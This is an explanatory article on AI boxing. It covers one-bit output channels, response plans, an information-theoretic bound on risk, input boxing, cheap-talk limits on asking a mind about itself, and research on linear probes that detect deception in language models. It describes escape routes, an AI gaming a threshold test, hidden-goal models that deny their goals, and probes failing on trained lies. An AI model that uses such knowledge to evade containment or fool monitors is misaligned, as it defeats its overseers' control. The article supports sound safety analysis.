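# Inspecting a possibly hostile mind through a one-bit output channel, and the limits of AI boxing

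## The problem: a mind that may be hostile, a sealed box and one bit

AI boxing means running an artificial mind while cutting it off from the outside world, except through channels its operators have chosen. Computer scientists also call it confinement or containment. The box may be an isolated computer, a locked room around the computer, a simulated world inside it, or several of these nested together. The operators are the people who run the box, set the questions and act on the answers. They want to learn about the mind, or from it, while letting it affect the rest of the world as little as possible.

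Boxing matters most when the mind may be hostile. Here, a hostile mind is one whose aims conflict with the operators' aims and that will choose its outputs to serve its own, with or without malice. The problem is hard when such a mind is also far cleverer than the operators, because they can't count on noticing when it misleads them. Under the strictest proposal for this case, the operators seal the mind in a simulation, let out only the answer to one yes-or-no question, and destroy everything else.

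### Why anyone would run such a mind

Operators can't reliably avoid the danger by leaving hostile minds switched off, because they mostly can't tell which minds are hostile until they have run them. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) expect the first AI with human-level general intelligence to be an experimental system with bugs, possibly one designed for a narrower job that turned out more capable than planned. Its makers will need to test it, as they test all software, but they must run it to do so, and running it may be unsafe before they have the test results.

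Their example is an AI trained to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code, which they can use to set the score to the largest number that fits in its field, 2³¹ − 1. A capable AI could find the same bugs. If the software around the game stored scores in a larger format, a higher score would still be possible, and the AI would have a reason to break out of the simulated console and into the host computer, even though nobody trained it to escape.

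Another, less defensive reason to run a mind one doesn't trust is that it may know useful things, so much of the writing on boxes is about oracles, AIs that are only allowed to answer questions.

### The dilemma of the output channel

Disconnecting a machine from the internet is not enough to box it, because an output channel is any route by which what happens inside can affect the outside, including any the designers did not intend. Babcock and colleagues, for example, require a container to block radio signals from the machine's own circuits and to prevent stored information from surviving from one test to the next. In 2016 they knew of no software that met all their requirements, though they thought engineers could build it, largely from existing techniques.

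Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even in a perfect box, an AI can affect the world through its answers. A box that lets nothing out is safe but useless. Any output that tells the operators something will change what they believe, and presumably what they do, and to that extent the AI is acting on the world through them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe this with a small model. The oracle receives a question and picks one output from a list. Most outputs have no particular effect. They deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that at least one output, labelled *e*, would eventually bring about the oracle's release, whether by persuasion, bribery, blackmail or some subtler chain of events. An oracle that values release above all else will pick *e*, and greater intelligence only makes it better at finding *e*.

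In this model, one remedy is to shorten the list until *e* is no longer on it. A bit is one choice between two possibilities, and a choice among N possibilities carries log₂ N bits, the number of times one must double 1 to reach N. A choice among eight possibilities carries three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so three yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one of the eight. A choice among 1,024 carries ten bits. A message of a thousand characters from an alphabet of 32 symbols carries 5,000 bits, so there are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ such messages, too many for anyone ever to search for an *e*.

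At the other end of the scale, a box with only one possible output (N = 1) carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The operators already know what they will read, so this is the useless box again. A box needs at least two possible outputs for anyone to learn anything from it, and with N = 2 it carries one bit. The operators can think through both outputs before they switch the machine on.

The operators mostly have to think through their own conduct. They give a 0 or a 1 its meaning through a response plan, which sets out what they will do on a 0, on a 1, and on silence. They might decide to move on to a second test after a 0, and to abandon the design after a 1 or if nothing comes out. With such a plan in place, the most the mind can do through the intended channel is pick between courses of action that people wrote down beforehand. Without a plan, the operators have to discuss what to do after they see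 the bit, with no limits set in advance on where that discussion may lead.

### A short history of boxes

Boxing began as an ordinary problem in computer security. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* traces it to Butler Lampson, who asked in 1973 how to confine an arbitrary program so that it could pass information only to its caller. Lampson distinguished legitimate channels, which designers build in, such as a text terminal, from covert channels, which they did not foresee. Later accounts usually credit Eric Drexler with the idea of confining superhuman machines, although the sealed laboratories in his 1986 book *Engines Of Creation* hold assemblers, which are molecule-sized machines that build things atom by atom. Each laboratory is about as big as a thumb, with a workspace no wider than a human hair, and any attempt to open it sets off a charge that burns up the contents. Drexler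 designed it "to let out information, but not dangerous replicators or dangerous tools". That rule is sensible for molecular machines, which do damage by physically escaping, but a hostile mind can do damage through the information it lets out.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, credited Drexler with the view that people could confine superhuman devices and use their results safely, but called confinement "intrinsically impractical". Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have nearly two years to think for every minute of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally opened the door. Such advice would take many bits to convey. The philosopher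 David Chalmers was more hopeful about an early and partial use of boxes. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of one of his talks, Chalmers thought that simulated evolution was the most likely route to superhuman AI and also the safest, because it could take place inside a virtual world with no way out. In the version published in 2010, he granted that a truly leakproof world is impossible or pointless, since merely observing it lets information out. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, responded with a formal definition of the AI confinement problem and a protocol meant to gain time.

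### The single-bit proposal of 2010

In February 2010, a few months after Chalmers's talk, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, asked how strict an AI box could be. The question arose from role-plays in which a person playing a boxed AI had talked a human gatekeeper into letting it out. If allowing only text conversation is too loose a restriction, one alternative is to build no test AI and get the real one right the first time. The contributor looked for an option between these two. The strictest one proposed was a simulation whose only input is the simulating program and its starting conditions, and whose only output is one bit. The operators destroy everything else when the run ends.

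The post's three sample questions were whether the AI expanded to use more than half of the available resources, whether it maximised a given utility function F (a numerical score for outcomes), and whether it broke some rule R that the simulation imposed as a duty. The contributor conceded that any such test is more dangerous than having no test AI at all, but thought the knowledge might be worth the risk, and hoped that with few enough bits someone could guarantee safety using information theory alone.

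The sample questions differ in how hard they are to answer. A program can add up resources, and it can check a rule if somebody has written the rule in terms of things the simulation tracks. Determining whether an AI *maximised* F is much harder, because the answer depends on every course of action the AI could have taken but didn't. To compute that bit correctly, the operators might need a machine as clever as the one in the box.

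Readers raised two different kinds of objection. One was the moral objection that the operators would be creating intelligent beings in order to destroy them, for a single bit. The same reader added that if humanity is living in a simulation, or if some AI is modelling its creators to see how they behave, deleting AIs looks like an unprovoked betrayal. The contributor was more worried about the precedent, and replied that the gains to the actual world could outweigh the harm to one mind. The contributor also argued that an AI would not take its morals from human conduct unless someone had built it to do so or it saw an advantage in doing so.

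The other objection arose when a reader suggested loosening the rule to allow a game of Twenty Questions with the AI. People have played the game so often, the reader argued, that every sequence of answers has probably come up at least once without disaster. Another reader replied that the danger lay in what people had asked. "Yes, no, yes" is harmless after questions about a vegetable but may not be after questions about how to build a reactor. People could vet the questions until no sequence of answers would affect anything, but such questions are hardly worth asking, so the old dilemma remains whether the AI outputs twenty bits or one.

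### One run of a sealed probe

A sealed probe runs or examines the mind inside the box, reports one bit, and is then destroyed with its contents. Suppose the operators have a design for an AI meant to run a small factory, and they want to know whether it takes more than the job needs.

The researchers plan the test on paper before running the simulation. The simulated world holds 10,000 units of resources, and the question is whether the AI ever controls more than 5,000 of them. Defining "control" in code is hard, because an AI that has persuaded every other agent to do what it wants may own nothing. The researchers also write the response plan and fix the starting conditions, which include the AI's program, the laws of the simulated world and the number of steps the simulation will run. Following Babcock and colleagues, they make all randomness come from one explicit seed, so that the same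 starting conditions always produce the same history.

Then they seal the box, and nothing more goes in. A small counting program, which the AI cannot reach if the engineers have done their work properly, tracks the ledger of resources. At the last step it stores a 1 if the AI's share ever passed 5,000, and a 0 otherwise. The box releases the bit at a time the operators fixed beforehand, so the timing doesn't reveal whether the run finished early or late. Meanwhile the device destroys everything except the bit. Ordinary deletion may not be enough. Babcock and colleagues insist that the AI must never be able to rewrite firmware, the low-level software inside the hardware, because something hidden there could survive an erasure.

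The operators read a 1 and abandon the design, as planned. They don't know when the AI passed 5,000 units, or whether it did so by stealing or saving, and the records that would show this are gone. They can rerun the simulation from the same start with a different question and get a second bit about the same history. Twenty runs would give them twenty bits, but the AI's conduct inside the simulation would then determine which of 2²⁰ (about a million) possible reports they get. Babcock and colleagues considered a milder restriction, which limits the AI to answering a few multiple-choice questions. They thought it would work against an AI that tries to persuade people to release it, but would make the AI so much less useful that few developers would accept it.

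### Who chooses the bit

In the factory example, a counter produces the bit, and the AI never answers anything. This is one of three methods, which differ in how much control the mind has over the bit.

The operators could ask the mind itself whether it will take more than half. This would make it the extreme case of what Armstrong and O'Rourke call a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a short list fixed in advance. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) also lists restricting answers to yes or no as a control that operators can add to physical containment. Armstrong and O'Rourke judge it highly unlikely that a bare yes or no would get the oracle released. They may well be right, but an answer that is safe to hear can still be false, because the mind chooses the bit and a hostile mind will choose whichever answer serves it.

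An instrument such as the counter doesn't rely on what the mind says about itself. It may record what the mind does in its simulated world, or it may examine the mind's internal workings. The operators choose what to measure and where to set the threshold, but the reading depends partly on facts the mind controls. Babcock and colleagues expect that an AI which knows it is under test will want to pass, even when the test is for a property it lacks. A grasping AI that guesses what the counter is for can stop at 4,999 to stay below the threshold.

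The remaining design uses a verifier, a simple trusted program that checks a proof or certificate and reports only whether it is valid (1) or not (0). The mind would have to submit a proof that, from these starting conditions, it never takes more than half. The operators see only the verdict, not the proof. The mind can always produce a 0 by submitting nonsense or nothing, but if the verifier is sound, the mind can produce a 1 only when a valid proof exists.

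## How much influence fits into one bit

Whichever method produces the bit, it has no effect until the operators act on it. If they plan only to record the answer in a logbook, the worst a hostile mind can do is cause a false entry, but if they have promised to evacuate a city on a 1, it can cause an evacuation.

### The response plan sets the stakes

Suppose a government has drafted two policies for rebuilding its power grid and can't choose between them. It asks a boxed mind which is better and commits to adopting its choice. That single bit could make a difference of thousands of lives over the following decades. But the mind can't propose a third policy or change a clause in either draft. If it is hostile, it may pick the worse policy, which a coin flip would also do half the time.

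In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a way to count such influence in bits. The count is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that a random choice would turn out at least as well by the chooser's own standards. When the mind chooses between two draft policies, a coin flip would pick its preferred one half the time, so the mind exerts log₂ 2 = 1 bit of optimisation power. It would exert the same amount in choosing between two brands of tea. The officials did far more to determine the outcome when they narrowed all possible policies to two drafts. The bit count therefore measures how far the mind can depart from chance, while the amount at stake depends on the drafts and on the promise to follow the answer.

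### At most 2ⁿ times worse than a coin

The comparison with a coin leads to a general bound. Suppose someone secretly replaces the mind's output with n random bits, and the operators follow their response plan as if the mind had answered. Let p be the chance that this ends in disaster, however the operators define it. If a hostile mind chooses the n bits instead, and the plan stays the same, the chance of disaster is at most 2ⁿ × p.

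The proof is short. Let w stand for the state of the world, including facts the operators don't know, such as a hidden fault in their equipment. Let d(w, y) be the chance of disaster when the world is w and the output is y. Random bits produce each of the 2ⁿ outputs equally often, so in world w their risk is the average of d(w, y) over all the outputs. Now let the mind know w perfectly and choose the most dangerous output for it. The risk it achieves is the largest of the numbers that went into the average. None of them is negative, so the largest can't exceed their sum, and the sum is 2ⁿ times the average:

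max over y of d(w, y) ≤ sum over y of d(w, y) = 2ⁿ × (risk from random bits in world w)

This is true in every possible world, so it is also true on average across worlds, weighted by their probability. The argument does not depend on the mind's intelligence or aims.

Statisticians use the same inequality to guard against accidental overfitting. When analysts look at the results of one test before choosing the next, and run both on the same data, they can find a pattern that exists only in those data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) considers a second analysis that takes the output of a first as its input. Suppose that for each fixed input the second analysis goes wrong on at most a fraction β of possible datasets. If the first analysis can produce N different outputs, the chance that the two in sequence go wrong is at most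 N × β. For the box, the dataset corresponds to the hidden facts, the first analysis to the mind, and the second to the response plan. The paper also covers long chains, in which each step depends on the outputs of all the earlier ones. The numbers of possible outputs multiply, so operators who run a sealed probe ten times must count ten bits, even if they destroy the mind after each run.

Suppose that random bits would lead to disaster one time in a million:

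| Output bits (n) | Possible outputs | Highest possible risk under the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 in a million |
| 2 | 4 | 4 in a million |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 19 | 524,288 | about 52% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | over 100%, so no limit |

At twenty bits, the bound no longer rules out that the mind can cause a disaster at will, though the mind may still be unable to.

A mind can reach the ceiling for one bit. Suppose the next experiment will be held in the east laboratory if the output is 0 and in the west laboratory if it is 1. Each laboratory has a one-in-a-million chance of a hidden fault that would turn the experiment into a disaster, and the two are never faulty together. A coin flip would pick a faulty laboratory one time in a million. A mind that knows about the faults can pick the faulty laboratory whenever there is one, which is two times in a million.

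n must be the length of the longest message the box can send, because a low average isn't enough. Dwork and colleagues point this out for mutual information, which measures how many bits the output reveals on average about the hidden facts. With an average of one bit and a baseline risk of one in a million, their formula allows a disaster about 2.5% of the time, more than ten thousand times the ceiling for a true one-bit box. A box can keep its average low by printing the same harmless line nearly every day, and still print a page on the rare day when the hidden facts are right for it.

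The same arithmetic appears in a proposal for restraining AI agents without a box. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, announced Jessica Taylor's work on "quantilizers". A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of actions, such as the things a human might do, and picks at random among the best-scoring 10%, or 1%, of them. Taylor showed that the expected cost of using the top 10% is at most 10 times that of relying on the trusted source, and at most 100 times for the top 1%. Choosing n bits is much the same as quantilizing at the top 1/2ⁿ, because about one in 2ⁿ randomly drawn actions belongs to that top fraction, so it takes about n bits to point to one in a long list.

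The two ideas also share their weaknesses. According to MIRI, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when the trusted actions tend to turn out extremely well or extremely badly. A box has similar problems when it is run many times in a row, or when the response plan would be dangerous even if a coin flip chose the bit.

### Plans too dangerous for a coin

If a 1 means "release it", random bits would release the mind half the time. If release is a disaster, p is already 1/2 and the bound is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which doesn't stop the mind from causing the disaster by choosing 1.

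So the bound can only preserve safety that the plan already has. Operators who want to rely on it must first write a plan that they would accept if a coin flip chose the bit. In the factory example, a false 0 does little harm because a 0 leads only to a second test. If a 0 led straight to handing over the factory, a coin flip would hand it over half the time, and the bound would not make that plan safe.

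Even with a good plan, the bound holds only if the mind has no other channel. If the mind can influence when or whether the bit arrives, there are more than two possible outputs, and the operators must count them all.

The plan must also stay unchanged after the operators estimate p. Suppose they read a 1, find it alarming and call a meeting that the plan didn't mention. Then d(w, 1) is the risk of whatever the meeting decides, which nobody has examined. The same problem arises if the mind helped to write the plan, or if the operators revised it after the mind's earlier answers without counting the bits in those answers.

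It is also hard to estimate p. The operators could rehearse with real coin tosses while the staff believe the answers come from the mind. This would expose gross mistakes in the plan, but it would not distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in ten thousand. For that, the operators have to reason about each branch, which is feasible when there are two but would be hopeless with a million.

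The bound also helps to settle the exchange about Twenty Questions in the 2010 LessWrong thread, where one reader relied on the game's harmless record and another replied that the danger lies in the questions. If all 2²⁰ sequences of answers have come up in parlour games and done no harm, then p is zero for a plan that consists of guessing vegetables. The bound, 2²⁰ × p, is also zero, so a superintelligence could safely play that game. But d(w, y) depends on the plan, which includes the questions. If the questions are about building a reactor, all 2²⁰ values of d may change, and the record of parlour games is no evidence that the answers are safe.

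Players also choose each question after hearing the last answer. To plan such a game in advance, the operators would have to write one opening question, two possible second questions, four possible third questions and so on, for a total of 1,048,575. Vetting each question separately wouldn't be enough, since answers that are safe individually can be dangerous together. If the operators improvise instead, nobody has examined most of the branches, and the mind's answers steer the game into one of them.

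### Limits on what the mind knows

The proof of the bound assumed that the mind knows every hidden fact about the world. If it knows none of them, the most dangerous thing it can do is always give the output that is most dangerous on average. In the example of the two laboratories, ignorance cuts the risk only from two in a million to one in a million. Ignorance could reduce the risk far more for long outputs. Suppose that each of the roughly one million twenty-bit sequences is disastrous in about one world in a million, with a different set of worlds for each sequence. An ignorant mind could then cause disaster with a probability of only about one in a million, while a mind that knows which world it is in could cause it every time.

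Input boxing is a proposal to contain a mind by limiting what it can find out, whereas most boxes limit what it can send. Its proponents assume the worst case, in which the mind draws every conclusion its information permits, and they track how many bits of information it has. The mind starts with the bits in its initial conditions, gains more through its senses and uses bits up when it acts. If every escape requires at least a certain number of bits about the outside world, and the mind has fewer, it can't escape, however clever it is.

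The proposal draws on a theorem about control in general. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared two kinds of controller. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system, like a heater on a timer. A closed-loop controller looks first, like a thermostat. They measured success by how much the controller reduces the system's entropy, which is the uncertainty about its state in bits, and proved that

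ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy reduction a controller achieves by observing the system, ΔH_open is the most any controller could achieve without observing it, and I(X; C) is the information the controller C has gathered about the system X. Each bit of information allows at most one further bit of reduction.

In their simplest example, a system is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, and a controller can either leave the state alone or flip it. If the controller doesn't look at the state first, it can't reduce the entropy, because both states are still equally likely after a flip. Looking gives it one bit of information. It can then flip the state only when it finds a 1, so the system always ends at 0 and its entropy falls by exactly one bit.

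This limit is real, and Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to more general, convex cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021). But the limit is a poor guide to danger. Touchette and Lloyd note that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy, and that the controller in their example would need no information if it had an action that forces both states to 0. The theorem also applies only to making a system more orderly. An explosion makes things less orderly, so a mind could wreck a building while knowing very little about it.

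The researcher John Wentworth asked whether a similar rule holds for influence in a broader sense. He conjectured that observing N more bits lets a system perform at most N more bits of optimisation, measured by how much an onlooker could learn about the system's goal from the outcome. He then concluded that this is false because of a counterexample in which a random 50-bit password guards a channel that can carry a million-bit message. The sender submits a message together with a guess at the password. If the guess is right, the message becomes the outcome, and if it is wrong, the outcome is 0. A sender who doesn't know the password succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through. A sender who has observed the password gets all million bits through, so observing 50 bits has increased its influence by about a million bits.

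This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because the two results measure different things. While the lock is shut, the outcome is almost certainly 0, so its entropy is already close to zero and the sender hasn't had to observe anything. The password adds a choice among a vast number of outcomes, which their theorem doesn't limit.

A single observed bit can have a similar effect. If a coin toss decides whether a channel accepts only even or only odd numbers, a sender who knows the result always gets through, and one who doesn't gets through half the time. Knowing that one bit therefore roughly doubles what the sender can convey, and since the message can be any length, the gain has no upper limit. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a follow-up to Wentworth's question, accepts this answer but adds that the world must already be set up so that the bit has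 such an effect. Bank passwords and safe combinations work because someone built the bank and the safe. Operators of an AI box build the same kind of arrangement when they create a response plan.

Proponents of input boxing reply that the password in such counterexamples is valuable because it gives access to more information, which a box can also cut off. That is a fair answer where the password gives access to a library, but it doesn't address Wentworth's example, in which the sender observes the password, learns nothing afterwards and still sends a million bits of its own choosing. The limit on a sealed probe's output protects it from that example, since the probe has no million-bit channel for a password to open.

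Another weakness of counting bits is that nobody knows how many bits about the outside world a mind needs to escape. If it needs only one short password, the safe limit may be close to zero. The proponents also concede that inputs are hard to count. They give the example of a single low-resolution camera. Nearby voices and magnetic fields could subtly disturb its picture, and a clever enough mind could learn about both from the picture.

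### How much a mind can infer from little data

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* argues against the intuition that a mind with little data can't learn much. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140, and the stars begin to change in brightness, one star per second, each by a factor of exactly 256. The pattern of brighter and dimmer stars encodes a picture, a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each, or 4,194,304 bits. It takes about a month and a half to arrive, and the next one comes ten years later. From the first few pictures, physicists work out that they are seeing objects in a space with three dimensions of one kind and two of another, and they derive much of its physics. Eventually people conclude that they are living in a simulation run by slow and rather dim beings. The humans pretend to be stupid, persuade their keepers to give them access to the keepers'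 own network, and escape, all within three days of the keepers' time.

Yudkowsky claims that, in the real world, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He grants in the story that there is a limit, because one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Singling out one of a million equally likely hypotheses therefore takes about twenty bits. But he warns against assuming that a bounded quantity must be small, and gives the power output of a supernova as an example.

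Yudkowsky made up the keepers' physics, so the story is no evidence of how much a real mind could infer from a real webcam. The arithmetic is still sound, and even one of the story's pictures holds over four million bits, far more than twenty. The physicists in the story also learn laws, which is a further problem for input boxing because a law applies to many more cases than a fact about one particular thing. The name of the right catalyst for making ammonia takes up very few bits, and chemists have used that catalyst to make enormous amounts of fertiliser and explosives.

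However, the prisoners in the story need more than knowledge to escape. They hold long conversations with their keepers and then send messages across the keepers' network. In a sealed probe, the same civilisation could work out all of its keepers' physics and psychology and still have only one bit to send. The 2ⁿ bound holds even for a mind that knows everything, so nothing the prisoners infer can weaken it.

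Operators can still try to keep particular facts from the mind. Yudkowsky also states the relevant principle, that a bit carries no information about anything it doesn't correlate with across the worlds the mind considers possible. *Side-channels*, a short post, applies this principle to AI and argues that developers could stop a system built for one task from learning any particular facts about subjects such as human psychology or virology. They would have to train it only on inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds made of organosilicon had built it and atoms followed different laws. They would also have to run it without a clock, network access or any source of randomness, on memory that corrects its own errors. According to the post, neither condition is likely to hold by default. A model trained on human writing doesn't meet the first.

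## What the bit tells you: asking the mind and measuring it

The 2ⁿ bound limits the harm a bit can do whether or not the bit is true. But the bit gives the operators evidence of whether the mind is hostile only if hostile and benign minds would produce it at different rates.

### Asking the mind

Suppose the operators think there is a 10% chance that the mind is hostile, and they ask it whether it is safe to release. A benign mind would say yes, and a hostile mind that wants release would also say yes, because that is what a benign mind would say. Out of 1,000 such minds, all would say yes and 100 would be hostile, so the answer leaves the operators' estimate at 10%.

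Bayes's rule gives the general form of this calculation:

odds of hostility after the bit = odds before × (chance of this bit from a hostile mind ÷ chance of this bit from a benign mind)

Here the odds before the answer are 1 to 9 and the fraction in brackets is 1, so the odds stay the same. If a fifth of the hostile minds confessed, 80 hostile minds and 900 benign ones would say yes, and a yes would lower the chance of hostility to about 8%. If instead a tenth of the benign minds admitted to doubts, 100 hostile minds and 810 benign ones would say yes, and a yes would raise the chance to 11%. Every mind that said no would then be benign. Sensible operators would start to trust the minds that said no, so a clever hostile mind would start saying no.

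Economists call such messages cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending them and the listener can't check them. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that every game of cheap talk has a "babbling" equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In a babbling equilibrium, the sender's message doesn't depend on what the sender knows, and the listener ignores the message. No other kind of equilibrium exists when one side's gain is always the other's loss, or when the sender wants the same action from the listener whatever the truth is.

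A mind that wants release, whether or not it is hostile, is in the second position. If one answer made release more likely than the other in equilibrium, every mind that wanted release would give that answer. The answer would then carry no information, and the operators would have no reason to act on it.

Partly shared interests allow some honest communication. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number and a listener who chooses an action that affects them both. It proves that in equilibrium the sender effectively reports only which of several intervals the number lies in, and that closer preferences allow more informative reports.

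For a boxed mind, the number might be the right share of a power supply to give a factory, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The operators want to allot that share, the mind wants the factory to get an extra amount *b*, and each side's loss is proportional to the square of the distance from the share it wants. The formula in Wolitzky's lecture implies that a report of "low" or "high" can be honest if the boundary between them is ½ − 2*b*. With *b* = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the operators allot 0.15 on "low" and 0.65 on "high", the midpoints of the two intervals. If the right share is exactly 0.3, the mind wants 0.4, which is equally far from both allotments, so it gains nothing by lying. No honest three-way report is possible at this *b*, so one bit is enough for everything the mind can credibly convey. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the boundary is 0 and the operators learn nothing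 from the bit.

The sender's aims don't have to be friendly, as long as they don't conflict with the listener's on the question asked. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller only wants a sale, so "buy something" is useless advice. But the seller can honestly name the better good, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves the buyer better off. Similarly, a mind that only wants to be put to work might honestly report which of two jobs suits it better, though not whether it should have either. Wolitzky questions how robust such equilibria are, because the seller is indifferent between the two messages and even a slight preference could determine which one is sent. A hostile mind with plans of its own will seldom be indifferent between two jobs.

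A response plan changes the cheap-talk game slightly because it lets the operators commit to a course of action, which the listener in cheap talk can't do. Commitment makes more outcomes possible, but it can't separate hostile minds from benign ones if they all prefer the same branch of the plan. The operators can try rewarding honest answers, demanding a proof they can check, or measuring the mind instead of asking it.

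### Measuring the mind

An instrument inside the box examines the mind's internal state and sends out "hostile" or "clean". We can judge the instrument by its detection rate (the share of hostile minds it labels hostile) and its false-alarm rate (the share of benign minds it labels hostile).

With a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the instrument would flag 95 of the 100 hostile minds in the 1,000 and miss 5. It would also flag 9 of the 900 benign minds and clear the other 891. The chance that a mind is hostile is therefore 95 in 104, or about 91%, after an alarm, and 5 in 896, or about 0.6%, after a clean reading.

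Here is what happens if the detection rate falls while the false-alarm rate stays at 1%:

| Detection rate | Chance of hostility after "clean" | Chance of hostility after "hostile" |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 91% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 53% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |

As the detection rate falls, a clean reading loses its value much sooner than an alarm does. An instrument that catches half of all hostile minds still makes a good alarm, but a clean reading from it only about halves the probability that a mind is hostile. In the last row, the detection rate has fallen to the false-alarm rate, so the instrument provides no evidence. It would still be right about 892 of the 1,000 minds, an accuracy of 89%, because most of them are benign and it clears nearly every mind.

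If the operators think there is a 10% chance that the mind is hostile, their uncertainty is 0.47 bits. This is less than one bit because they already expect the mind to be benign. The box sends one bit whether they ask the mind or measure it, but the 95% instrument removes 0.38 bits of this uncertainty on average, while asking removes none.

Repeating the measurement may not help, because a rerun from the same starting state reproduces the error. A second reading adds evidence only to the extent that its errors are independent of those in the first.

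### Probes for deception

Researchers have built instruments of this kind for language models. As a model processes text, it computes many numbers, called activations. One such instrument, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to examples labelled honest or deceptive.

Much of the recent work starts from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built in 2025. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, describe and test it in *Did you lie?*. The original team paired simple factual statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive, and fitted the probe to the difference in the model's activations. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary answers, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney and colleagues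 repeated the work, corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and found that the probe caught 73.2%. These rates apply to answers, not whole minds, so they fit the Bayes calculation only roughly. With a 10% prior, though, the correction raises the chance of deception after a clean reading from 0.4% to 2.9%.

In those tests, a prompt had told the model to lie. A hostile mind would lie because of something it had learned, so Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hold secrets, reason about them in private notes and deny them when asked. One of these models believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, then denies having any information about the user's gender.

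The researchers scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers cleared. It equals 50% exactly when the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. The 2025 probe had a median of 85% on prompted lies and 52% on trained ones, so at that threshold it is almost useless on trained lies. A new probe, which reads the activations while the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 81% on prompted lies to 65% on trained ones. The best detector, at 82%, was another AI that read the private notes, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only lies where the notes revealed the secret.

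Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many, and a strong hope that they will support claims such as 95% confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They think the methods they tested are far from fulfilling the strong hope. A sealed probe depends on the strong hope, because its operators see only one reading and have no other tools to check it against.

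Training for reward can damage a reading even more. Researchers often measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect probe gets 1, a coin flip gets 0.5, and a probe below 0.5 tends to rank honesty and deception the wrong way round. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites scores of 0.96 to 0.999 on instructed deception, but an average of 0.376 across four models after reward training that never targeted the probe. In the paper's own experiments, probes fitted only where the model was answering truthfully scored near zero on lies, while probes fitted on a mixture of truthful and deceptive contexts scored 1. That would happen if the unsuccessful probes had learned to recognise the answer the model was about to give. A truthful model's answer matches the truth, so nobody would notice the mistake until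 the model lied. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports a similar weakness, that probes pick up accidental patterns in their training examples, and concludes that deception is too varied for a universal probe.

The newest results are much better. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) collected 163,016 labelled transcripts and trained larger probes that read six layers of a model across the whole final exchange. In the training transcripts, an outsider can tell that a statement is false because it contradicts something earlier in the text. The probes were then tested on lies that no outsider could identify, where two models deny having the same hidden goal in the same words but only one of them has it. The tests used seven kinds of secret-keeping model from Cooney and colleagues and one made for the paper. The probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on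 five of the eight.

Their own model had a secret goal of steering business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs. It pursued the goal, and lied about it, only when its instructions marked the user as a business customer. With such a user, the best probe caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false-alarm rate. By the same Bayes calculation, a clean reading would lower a 10% suspicion to 0.7%. When the instructions marked the user as a free customer, the model again denied having the goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of its denials, the same as its false-alarm rate. This is a real example of the case in the table's last row. A clean reading would leave the suspicion at exactly 10%, even though the network still contained the goal.

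Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free customers in some sense believes it has no hidden goal, and a lie detector can only be as accurate as the model's own belief. This seriously limits a sealed probe, because the operators have to choose which situation to put the mind in before they take the reading, and a clean reading in that situation may give them no information about the others.

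The probes also detect some deception that arose from ordinary development instead of being planted. Language models developed in China often make false statements on politically sensitive subjects, and on 90 such questions every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. But on the eight models with hidden goals, a much simpler measure did about as well as the best type of probe. It compares how likely the model was to admit to lying with how likely it was to deny it, and its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. This suggests that some of these models came measurably close to confessing, which a competent hostile mind would have strong reason to avoid.

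### Blind audits

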